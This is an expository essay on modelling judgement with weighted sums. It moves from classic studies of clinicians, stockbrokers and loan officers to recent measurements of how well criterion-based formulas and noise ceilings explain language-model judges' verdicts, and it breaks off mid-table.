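rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the expert's accuracy, measured by the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
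- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the sum fitted to them. It is low if the criteria don't reveal much about the outcome.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the sum fitted to those verdicts. Its square is the explained variance, R².
- G is the correlation between the totals of the two sums. It is high if the expert's fitted weights rank cases in much the same way as the best weights do.
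- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert notices something that the sums miss and that really does affect the outcome, such as an interaction.

The two square roots measure how much each sum leaves unexplained.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gives numbers for each term. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, and these diagnoses served as the outcomes. The psychologist Paul Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered and that adding up single scales would therefore work badly.

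On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, so the equation gives

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

The clinicians' actual average was 0.28. The small difference comes from averaging each term separately. Most of their accuracy therefore came from the part of their judgement that a weighted sum captures, and only about a sixth from everything else. The task was also hard, since even the best weighted sum had a correlation of only 0.46 with the diagnoses.

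Rₛ only partly measures the judge's consistency, though researchers often call it that. A clinician who applied a complicated rule perfectly, always giving the same profile the same rating, would still have an Rₛ below 1. C doesn't fully solve this problem, because it detects a complicated rule only if the rule helps to predict the outcome. A clinician could rely heavily on patterns unrelated to psychosis and still have a C of zero.

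### How closely sums fit experts' verdicts

An Rₛ of 0.77 means that a weighted sum accounts for about 59% of the variation in a typical clinician's ratings. Goldberg wrote that, in many kinds of clinical decision, a weighted sum predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own earlier ratings of the same cases do. If so, a better formula could improve the predictions only slightly.

The fit can be much looser. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study in which 16 managers at an insurance company judged 200 files on its sales agents. The researchers tested each manager's formula on files they hadn't used to fit it. The correlations between the formulas' predictions and the managers' verdicts ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 (an R² of 0.20 to 0.49). Some of the shortfall is probably estimation error, because each file contained 66 criteria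 and 200 files are too few to estimate 66 weights well. When the researchers averaged the managers' verdicts, the correlation rose to 0.74.

Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer (1968) tested whether interactions account for the rest by asking radiologists to judge from signs on an X-ray whether stomach ulcers were malignant. They used analysis of variance to split the variation in the verdicts into a part for each sign alone and a part for each combination of signs. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that many of the radiologists' judgements involved interactions, but these had only a slight influence overall. A weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation.

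Slovic then used the same method on two stockbrokers, whose profession holds that facts about a share mean little on their own. Broker A chose 11 factors he would need to recommend a share, such as its dividend yield and the trend in the company's profit margin. Slovic gave each factor two levels, such as high and low, which makes 2,048 possible companies. He selected 128 of them so that the effects of single factors and of pairs of factors could still be separated. Both brokers rated all 128 on a nine-point scale from "strong recommendation not to buy" to a strong recommendation to buy.

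| Share of the broker's judgements | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to single factors | 72% | 80% |
| Variance due to interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions' share when effects are compared by size | 27% | 19% |

The interactions look negligible by the usual measure, their share of the variance, which depends on the square of each effect. If one effect moves the ratings by 3 points and another by 1, the smaller has a quarter of the total effect but only a tenth of the variance. Slovic thought the size of the effects was a better guide to what mattered to the brokers. He also argued that one could count a single factor's effect as part of an interaction whenever the factor takes part in one. By that rule, interactions make up 36% of Broker A's judgements and 85% of Broker B's. The same ratings can therefore support very different claims about how important interactions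 are.

At least some of the interactions were real. Slovic found six significant interactions for Broker A and five for Broker B, whereas chance alone would produce two or three per broker when testing 55 pairs of factors at the 5% level. More convincingly, two of the interactions appeared in both brokers' ratings in almost the same form.

Broker A saw a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and a bad sign when they were rising. He explained that a high yield makes up for poor earnings, but a company with rising margins should be putting its money into growth. No weighted sum can represent this interaction, even if it applies a curve to each factor. The interaction had little effect on the overall fit because the other factors mattered much more.

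The early analyses also missed a nonlinear pattern in the clinicians' ratings. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the ratings that Meehl collected, the source of Goldberg's data, and attributed earlier failures to find nonlinearity to a lack of good nonlinear formulas. Its formulas included the "scatter" of a patient's scores, meaning how widely they are spread. Scores of 70, 70 and 70 have the same average as scores of 50, 70 and 90, but a clinician might find the patient with one very high score more worrying. These formulas fitted the clinicians' ratings better than a weighted sum did. A search for products of pairs of scores could easily miss such a pattern, because scatter depends on the whole profile.

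### Formulas that predict better than the expert they copy

Goldberg mainly asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's ratings would identify psychotic patients better than the clinician did. The formula never uses the true diagnoses, so it can only copy the clinician's weights. Psychologists call this "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

The formula was more accurate than the clinician for 25 of the 29 clinicians (Dawes later gave the number as 26). The advantage was small. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.31, and the largest gain was 0.07. The advantage mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted each formula to half the patients and tested it on the other half, the formula did better in 86% of the comparisons, and it did better in 72% when he fitted it to only a tenth of the patients.

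The clinicians did better than their formulas in one group of 181 patients, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.13 for the formulas. The clinicians' average C was 0.19 in this group, higher than in any of the other six. We would expect this if the clinicians were picking up something useful there that a weighted sum could not.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study by Robert Libby. Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their judgements classified 72% correctly. By Libby's count, 77% of the officers did better than their own formulas.

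Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were very skewed, with extreme values for a few firms. An extreme value can dominate a weighted sum of raw scores, although a loan officer might see little difference between a very high ratio and an extremely high one. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and refitted the formulas, 72% of them did better than the officers. The disagreement was therefore about the curve for each criterion, not about interactions. The change in results also shows how much such a contest can depend on the analyst's choice of scale.

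In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, three pathologists' severity ratings failed to predict survival, but a weighted sum of the features they coded, fitted to the survival times, succeeded. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that formulas fitted to the pathologists' ratings instead did worse than the pathologists by 0.01. The study is often described as a victory for a formula over the doctors, which leaves out this difference between the two kinds of formula.

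The features did predict survival, so Rₑ was well above zero. Since the copied formulas still failed, G must have been close to zero by the lens model equation. This means the pathologists' weights were almost unrelated to the weights that predict survival, so applying the pathologists' weights more consistently didn't help. The pathologists may also have meant something by "severity" other than how long the patient would live.

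Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas, each fitted to a judge. On average, replacing judges with their formulas raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07. The formulas did better in 42 of the 52 tasks. The gains varied widely:

| Task | Average gain from the formula |
|---|---|
| Students predicting runners' marathon times | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Physicians assessing coronary artery disease | 0.07 |
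| Forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall | 0.00 |
| Clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests | −0.17 and −0.14 (in one study) |

The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts was −0.07 to 0.10, so we can't rule out that copying experts gains nothing on average.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also used figures corrected for measurement error and other faults in the studies. On a subset of 44 tasks, the correction raised the average gain from 0.07 to 0.23, and experts now gained slightly more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). The corrected figures estimate the gain under perfect measurement, so the uncorrected ones are more relevant to deciding whether to replace a real expert.

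### Why the formulas do well

The accuracy of a judge's formula is G × Rₑ, because a formula follows its own weights perfectly. If we subtract the judge's accuracy from this, the formula does better when

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is what judges lose by departing from their usual weights, and the right side is what they gain when those departures are justified. For Goldberg's typical clinician, the loss is about 0.07 and the gain is about 0.05, so the formula does slightly better than the clinician.

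Goldberg attributed the loss to inconsistency. Clinicians get bored, tired or distracted, and then give the same profile different ratings on different days. This random variation can't make them more accurate, and a formula removes it.

If that explanation is right, a formula should stop helping once the inconsistency has been removed in some other way. Averaging many judges' ratings removes it, because their random errors tend to cancel. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians and got a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical clinician's formula. A formula fitted to these average ratings scored 0.33, so it added nothing, which is consistent with that explanation.

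Consistency matters so much that the weights can be almost arbitrary. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5, used the same weights for every candidate, and checked how well the totals predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance. They repeated this 10,000 times. In another version, they drew new random weights for each candidate.

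| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The fixed random weights did better than the psychologists in 77% of the runs for Company A and in every run for both samples from Company B. In one of those samples, the psychologists did no better on average than weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next. (Yu and Kuncel calculated the best-fitting weights from the same candidates they tested them on, so the bottom row is somewhat too high.)

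Some of this inconsistency may come from differences between psychologists rather than from each psychologist being inconsistent. Each sample had 23 to 30 psychologists, who rated roughly 9 to 14 candidates each. If one gives more weight to leadership and another is stricter with everybody, their combined ratings will be inconsistent even if each applies a fixed rule. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to separate these two sources of inconsistency.

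The success of random weights also casts doubt on the idea that a formula works by capturing the expert's wisdom. In a study that Dawes describes, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for formulas fitted to their predictions and 0.51 for formulas with random weights of the right sign. The students knew whether each measure pointed to higher or lower grades, but their sense of how much each one mattered did not make the formulas more accurate. Dawes made the same argument in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

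Weighted sums also work because they approximate many other rules. Dawes requires the outcome to be "conditionally monotone" in the criteria, meaning that a higher score on any criterion predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are. The criteria can interact, as long as the interactions change only how much an improvement helps, not whether it helps.

Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson (1961) showed people ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness, and told them the value of each ellipse after they had guessed it. The value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the ellipse's levels on the three properties. This formula consists entirely of interactions, but the best weighted sum of i, j and k has a correlation of 0.97 with it. After training, people's guesses had an average correlation of 0.84 with the values, and weighted sums fitted to those guesses reached 0.89. So the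 fitted sums predicted the values better than the people did.

### Whether experts add

The fact that a weighted sum fits experts' judgements doesn't show that the experts compute one. In the ellipse experiment, the most accurate possible judge would multiply and then add the products, yet a weighted sum would still account for 94% of the variation in her answers.

A weighted sum can fit a judge's marks well even when she doesn't combine the scores by adding them. Suppose she marks essays from 1 to 5 on correctness and on clarity, and her overall mark is always the lower of the two. If all 25 combinations are equally common, the best weighted sum gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of 0.74, which is as good as the fit for many real experts. But the sum wrongly predicts that raising the higher of an essay's two scores will raise its overall mark.

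Researchers who ask experts to think aloud get different results. Slovic describes work by Benjamin Kleinmuntz, who recorded clinical psychologists and neurologists as they made diagnoses, then imitated them with computer programs that asked a series of questions, each determined by the answer to the last. Slovic said it was unclear whether other researchers had found so few interactions because experts don't use them or because the methods were bad at detecting them. The recordings don't prove that the experts follow branching rules, because what people report while thinking aloud may not be how they decide.

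There is some evidence that the weights fitted to a person's judgements reflect what matters to that person. Doherty and colleagues report that 40 accounting students each rated 160 imaginary job offers on 19 attributes. Eleven of them came back later and tried to pick out their own weights from the 40 sets, and seven succeeded. If all eleven had guessed at random, we would expect about 0.3 successes. The result doesn't show that the students reached their ratings by adding up weighted attributes, since weights fitted to the ratings of someone who followed a branching rule would also reveal which attributes that person cares about.

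### Objections to trusting the formula

In Goldberg's study, even the most accurate of the 29 clinicians had a lower correlation with the diagnoses (0.39) than the best weighted sum (0.46). Many people first react to the studies by saying that they used the wrong experts. Dawes recalls a university vice-president who told him, "we could surely do better by getting better judges." Dawes complained that critics always appealed to hypothetical experts and had failed for 25 years to produce any.

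A more serious objection is that experts can respond to rare but decisive facts. In Meehl's example, a formula may be good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can do better. Yu and Kuncel accept that an expert who spots a genuine red flag in a job candidate should overrule the formula. They reply that such cases are rare by definition, and that people also see red flags that aren't there, partly because red flags make good stories. Over many candidates, the harm from mistaken exceptions can outweigh the benefit from justified ones.

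That reply is convincing about average accuracy, which their correlations measure, but less so when one mistake can be a disaster. If a fact decides only one case in 200, ignoring it will barely change a correlation, even if that case matters more than all the others combined.

Experts may also use information that nobody coded. Most of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected gave judges written profiles, so a doctor could not notice, for example, that a patient looked pale. This design helps to explain why C is usually so small, with an average of 0.08 in earlier research that Kaufmann and colleagues cite.

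On the other hand, Einhorn's pathologists worked from real slides, and their overall ratings still failed to predict survival. Yu and Kuncel's psychologists may have seen candidates' CVs and met them in person, and they did worse than a sum of their own seven ratings. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing what to look at and coding it, but bad at combining the results. He compares this to chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a weaker expert but knows which ones deserve attention. On this view, a doctor who notices that pale patients do badly should add paleness to the list of criteria.

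The hardest cases to assess are those with no objective outcome, as is usual for essays and chatbot answers. Only 4 of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks used a subjective standard, such as another doctor's opinion. The average gain in these was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so they provide almost no evidence either way.

For such tasks, we can at least ask how well one judge predicts another. Doherty and colleagues adapt the lens model equation for this by putting a second judge in place of the outcome. If we ignore the small term with C, the correlation between two judges is about

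G × Rₛ₁ × Rₛ₂

where Rₛ₁ and Rₛ₂ show how closely each judge follows a weighted sum. Suppose two examiners have exactly the same weights, so that G is 1, but each has an Rₛ of only 0.7. Their marks will have a correlation of just 0.49, and they may blame their disagreements on different standards. If a formula replaces the first examiner, Rₛ₁ becomes 1 and the correlation with the second examiner rises to 0.7. But G would also be 1 if both examiners gave too much credit for length. The formula would then be better than either examiner at predicting the other's marks, and it would reward length just as much as they do.

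## How well weighted sums reproduce the verdicts of language models

Language models are easier to test than doctors or stockbrokers because researchers can ask one model for thousands of verdicts, ask about each criterion in a separate request, and repeat any question as often as they like. Two studies have measured how closely a weighted sum follows the verdicts of language-model judges, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, the weighted sum correctly predicted 82% of a typical judge's choices, while in the other it left roughly 30% to 93% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained.

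### Predicting judges from 87 criteria

Cao and colleagues gathered 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 language models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, pick the better answer in each pair. The models also compared the answers on 87 criteria, including factual accuracy, clarity, warmth, humour and verbosity. For each criterion, the model had to name the answer with more of that quality, whether or not more of it was better. The researchers sent a separate request for each criterion and repeated it with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

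Each reading entered the formula as 1 if, in both orders, the judge named answer A as having more of the quality, −1 if it named B both times, and 0 if it reported no difference or gave inconsistent replies. The researchers used logistic regression to fit 87 weights and a constant to each judge's choices. They then predicted each fifth of the choices using weights fitted to the other four fifths.

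The formula predicted 82.2% of the choices on average across 19 judges. The average excludes the two smallest models because, when comparing criteria, they picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 71.8% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B. It was 85.8% for Kimi-K3, the largest model.

Some of the criteria make verdicts easier to predict. For example, "strategy quality" had one of the largest weights, and asking which answer has the better strategy is close to asking which answer is better. A sum that includes such criteria can predict verdicts well even if it reveals little about what they depend on.

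### Where judges agree and disagree

When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the criteria, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. For example, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers, A and B, about home workouts, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that judged insight consistently found A more insightful. Seven people who judged 21 hand-picked cases similarly agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the criteria 92.8%. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus", meaning that judges often see the same qualities in the answers but prioritize them differently.

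The 85.9% covers only criteria on which each judge gave the same reading in both orders, about 22% of the possible comparisons. With a single reading per criterion and no such filter, agreement falls to 69.5%. When the researchers compared criteria and winners on the same answer pairs, single readings of the criteria agreed 76.5% of the time and overall verdicts 76.7%, so the judges agreed no more about criteria than about winners. Single readings are the fairer comparison because the researchers also asked for each overall verdict only once.

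Agreement also tends to be lower on the criteria that matter most. Across all 21 judges, two judges who picked different winners agreed 92.5% of the time about which answer was wordier, but only 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy. Agreement averaged 76.8% on the quarter of criteria with the largest weights, compared with 87.1% on the quarter with the smallest. Different priorities can't be the whole reason judges pick different winners, since they also disagree about which answer is right.

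### Different weights

The fitted weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.609 between two judges' sets of weights. To check whether this was just estimation error, the researchers fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data. The two sets matched closely, with correlations of 0.911 to 0.986 after a standard correction for using only half the data. The researchers also simulated judges with the same true weights, and the average correlation between those judges' fitted weights was 0.944.

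Every judge gave correctness a positive weight, but Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy. These comparisons use a version of the analysis that applied the majority's reading of each criterion to every judge. The formula was almost as accurate with these shared readings (82.0%) as with each judge's own.

Weights can differ a lot without changing the verdicts much. When the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the formula's accuracy on the data used for fitting fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they kept the weights and replaced the readings, it fell to 73.9%. They warn that these figures don't measure the relative importance of readings and weights, because replacing a judge's readings is a much bigger change than replacing 87 weights. But the small loss from replacing the weights resembles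 Dawes's result with random weights. Many of the 87 criteria overlap, such as depth, detail and informativeness, so moving weight from one to another barely changes the total.

Cao and colleagues also looked at cases in which two judges had consistent readings on at least 20 of the same criteria and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one criterion.

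Two judges who follow weighted sums with different weights can agree on every criterion and still pick different winners, so this does not necessarily count against weighted sums. Weak judges also raise the figure, which falls to about 12% without the two smallest models.

The figure also depends on how many criteria the judges must have in common:

| Criteria on which both judges have consistent readings | Share of cases with different winners despite full agreement |
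|---|---|
| At least 5 | 20.8% |
| At least 10 | 18.4% |
| At least 20 | 14.5% |
| At least 30 | 10.9% |
| At least 40 | 7.5% |

The decline may mean that much of the disagreement comes from criteria that at least one judge applied inconsistently. But it doesn't prove this, because answers that differ clearly on 40 criteria are probably easier to choose between anyway.

### Five criteria in one response

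Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that weighted sums reproduced verdicts much less well. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that users had asked chatbots. The judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, such as an early version of GPT-4. In a single response, it rates the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considers how much each criterion should count for this task and gives an overall verdict on the same scale.

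The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the five ratings to the overall verdicts. They also fitted a more flexible formula that adds 15 terms, made up of the square of each rating and the product of each pair of ratings.

| Judge | R² of the weighted sum | R² with squares and products | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
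| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37 to 0.38 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 87.4% to 90.5% |

In this setup, the judge writes down its five ratings before giving the verdict. If it reached the verdict by applying fixed weights to those ratings, a weighted sum would fit almost perfectly, apart from rounding to the five-point scale. The results are therefore good evidence that these judges did not use fixed weights to reach their verdicts.

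Faulty data may explain part of the shortfall. When the researchers' program couldn't find a rating in a model's response, it recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings without reasoning and for a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety ratings. But it affected at most about 5% of QwQ-32B's ratings and fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's, so most of the unexplained variation must have another source.

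The same five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the models' final leaderboard scores. Each score combines verdicts on 500 questions, which averages out much of what is peculiar to a single answer. There were also only about a dozen models, and if each counts as one observation, fitting five weights and a constant to random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.45. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a leaderboard almost perfectly even if it predicts the verdicts on individual answers poorly.

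### The halo effect

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of the five criteria, so the judge's five ratings provide little more information than one. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.93, a single score could capture about 94% of the variation in all five.

A likely cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences the ratings of its separate qualities. For example, a judge might rate an answer's style highly because its facts are right. Asking about each criterion in a separate request is supposed to prevent this. When Feuer and colleagues did so, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

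High correlations between criteria can also reflect real differences in the answers. One of the sets of models ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Nonsense from a very small model is less correct, less complete and worse written than a good answer, so even a judge with no halo effect would give correlated ratings.

Correlated criteria make the weights unreliable. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.93, the standard error of each weight is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.93²) ≈ 2.7). Regression could then give most of the weight to correctness in one sample and to completeness in another, although the two formulas would make similar predictions.

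The halo effect should make the sums fit better, so it can't explain why they fit so badly. If a general impression determines both the ratings and the verdict, the ratings will predict the verdict well, as happens when markers choose a grade first and then adjust their criterion scores to match it. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts seem to have followed neither its separate ratings nor a common impression behind them.

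There may be a halo effect in Cao and colleagues' data too, despite the separate requests. Two judges agreed about which answer was wordier 93.5% of the time when they picked the same winner and 92.5% when they didn't. For the correctness of the final answer, the figures were 91.9% and 66.0%. Judges may pick the answer they rate as more correct, or they may rate an answer as more correct because they already prefer it. The formula would predict the verdicts equally well in both cases, but correctness would affect the verdicts only in the first.

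### Comparing the two results

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the different measures. Accuracy can't be converted exactly to R², but we can roughly compare them for choices between two answers. Suppose a judge picks A and B equally often, and a formula matches the judge's choice 82.2% of the time, with its mistakes split evenly between the two. If we write the choices as 1 and −1, the correlation between the formula's picks and the judge's is 0.822 − 0.178 = 0.644, which squared gives an R² of 0.41.

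A formula that predicts 82% of a judge's choices may therefore leave 59% of the variance unexplained. By the same conversion, the accuracies for the 19 judges correspond to R² values from 0.19 to 0.55. The weighted sums in the other study had R² values from 0.07 to 0.70. For human experts, the formulas had R² values of about 0.59 for Goldberg's clinicians and 0.20 to 0.49 for the insurance managers.

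The different measures don't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. DeepSeek-R1-32B was tested in both. The formula with 87 criteria predicted 82.4% of its choices, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.42. With five criteria rated in the same response as the verdict, the R² was at most 0.26. The questions, the criteria or the way of asking must have made the model's verdicts harder to predict in the five-criteria study.

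Several differences between the two studies may explain why their results differ. The larger study has many more criteria, takes each reading in both orders and leaves tied verdicts out of the fit. In the smaller one, the judge must choose among five verdicts. Its unusual instructions tell the judge to decide on new weights for every task. They also say that short answers typically score higher on correctness, which mixes two criteria the judge is supposed to keep separate.

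Giving a judge a rubric doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more like a weighted sum. Cao and colleagues told four judges to apply a list of six criteria. The judges' original readings on the 87 criteria predicted their new verdicts less well than their old ones, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The rubric may have changed the judges' readings on the criteria as well as how they combined them.

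### What the sums may be missing

Weighted sums may leave part of the verdicts unexplained because the list of criteria omits something the judge responds to. This is plausible for a list of five. For example, empathy had one of the three largest positive weights for several of the 19 judges, and the shorter list has no such criterion. An omission is less plausible for a list of 87, although general criteria may still miss things that matter only for a particular question, such as whether a recipe uses the ingredients the user has.

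A formula can also include the right criteria but measure them too coarsely. Suppose a judge scores correctness and clarity out of ten, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Answer A gets 8 and 4, and answer B gets 7 and 9. The totals are 6.8 and 7.6, so the judge picks B. A formula that uses only which answer is ahead on each criterion gives A 0.7 for correctness and B 0.3 for clarity, so it wrongly predicts A. Cao and colleagues' formula has this limitation. Their judges also reported how large each difference was, but the researchers didn't analyse those replies.

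The weights may change with the question. Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2 on factual questions, and the reverse on creative ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common and the criteria are standardised and uncorrelated, the best fixed weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The verdicts have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the fixed weights leave errors with a variance of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. So 26% of the variance is unexplained, although the judge follows an exact weighted sum on every question. This is close to the roughly 30% that the weighted sum left unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, which had instructions to choose its weights according to the question.

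Interactions between the criteria could also be responsible. In Feuer and colleagues' data, adding squares and products of the five ratings raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04, so simple interactions among them are unlikely to explain much of the remaining variance. But this test was weak, because products of highly correlated criteria add little new information. Products of pairs also can't fully represent a rule that depends on three criteria at once, or a fatal flaw that cancels all other credit. Like the stockbrokers' interactions, such flaws can be real and still have little effect on R².

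Cao and colleagues' main formula has no interaction terms, and they list interactions and weights that vary by question as possible gaps in their model. Testing every pair of their criteria for interactions would add 3,741 terms.

### The noise ceiling

Some of the unexplained variation may be random, and no formula can predict that part. Suppose we ask a judge to score the same answer many times. Each score is the judge's average score for that answer plus a random deviation:

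verdict = average verdict + random deviation

A formula that uses only the question and the answer can at best predict the average, so the highest possible R² is

ceiling = variance of the average verdicts / total variance of single verdicts

Random variation in a model's verdicts limits how much of their variance any formula can explain. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If the random deviations are independent and equally variable each time, the ceiling equals the correlation between two sets of repeated verdicts. With a correlation of 0.8, no formula can explain more than 80% of the variance, so a formula with an R² of 0.6 would explain three quarters of the predictable variance.

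A perfect formula would predict one set of a judge's verdicts better than a second set from the same judge does, because the second set has random deviations of its own. The two sets have a correlation of 0.8, so the second explains only 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the first. A formula that predicts a judge as well as the judge's own repeated verdicts do may therefore still have room for improvement.

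When the verdict is a choice, the best formula always predicts the option that the judge picks more often. If a judge repeatedly shown the same pair picks A 90% of the time, that formula is wrong 10% of the time, while two repeats of the judgement disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. In general, the best formula's error rate is between half the rate at which two repeats disagree and the full rate.

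*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured such disagreements for four recent judges by running each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The questions were the same 500 from Arena-Hard, with ten models' answers to each.

| Judge | How often two repeats disagreed | Highest possible accuracy of a formula |
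|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 96.4% to 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 95.1% to 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 94.8% to 97.4% |

On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was higher, at 9.71%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the platform could sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the model again. The disagreements were concentrated in a small share of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two repeats disagreed about 40% of the time.

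A judge's verdicts on the same pair of answers vary more when the answers are close in quality and the temperature is higher. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Even the best formula would therefore match only about 86% or 87% of the verdicts. At a temperature of zero, these figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9% of verdicts differing. The order of the answers also varied between repeats, so some of this variation may come from position rather than chance.

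Cao and colleagues' formulas were wrong about 18% of the time. Random variation in their judges' verdicts would explain at most about 5 of those 18 percentage points if the judges were as steady as Ayyagari's were on Arena-Hard, but it could explain about 14 if they were as variable as Yagubyan's were at a temperature of 1. The researchers asked for each overall verdict only once, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

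A noise ceiling measured on one set of answers may not apply to another. Yagubyan also had the judges score single answers from 1 to 10. The reliability of GPT-4o-mini's scores, which is their noise ceiling, was 0.575, but Feuer and colleagues' weighted sum had an R² of 0.70 for the same model. This is possible partly because Yagubyan's answers were all good, with average scores above 9. Across the two judges, the variance was about 0.36 for the random deviations and about 0.44 for the answers' average scores, which gives a ceiling of 0.55. If the answers had varied more in quality, with a variance of 2.25 in their average scores, the same random deviations would give a ceiling of 0.86.

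The other reason is that Feuer and colleagues' judges gave the ratings and the verdict in the same response. If a judge overlooks an error on one occasion, both its correctness rating and its verdict will be too high. A sum of the ratings can then predict part of the random deviation in the verdict, which a formula based on ratings from separate requests could not do. The ordinary noise ceiling therefore doesn't limit the R² in that study, which makes it even more surprising that most of the values were so low.

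Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, describe the variation that a rubric's criteria don't explain as "implicit bias" from outside the rubric. That is too strong unless random variation has been subtracted. A judge would also count as biased if it sensibly gave style more weight in a poem than in a proof. They did run each judgement five times to measure random variation, which is the right first step in separating it from bias.

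### How to separate the explanations

We could distinguish these explanations by using one judge and one set of answer pairs throughout. The judge would give an overall verdict on each pair many times, in both orders. In separate requests, it would rate each pair several times on each criterion, recording which answer is better and by how much.

The repeated verdicts would give the noise ceiling, and averaging them would remove most of the random variation. If single verdicts have a reliability of r, the average of n verdicts has a reliability of

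nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r = 0.6, averaging ten verdicts raises the reliability to 6/6.4, or about 0.94. We could then fit a weighted sum to the averages, make the formula more flexible one step at a time, and test each version on questions we didn't use for fitting.

| Explanation | Result we would expect |
|---|---|
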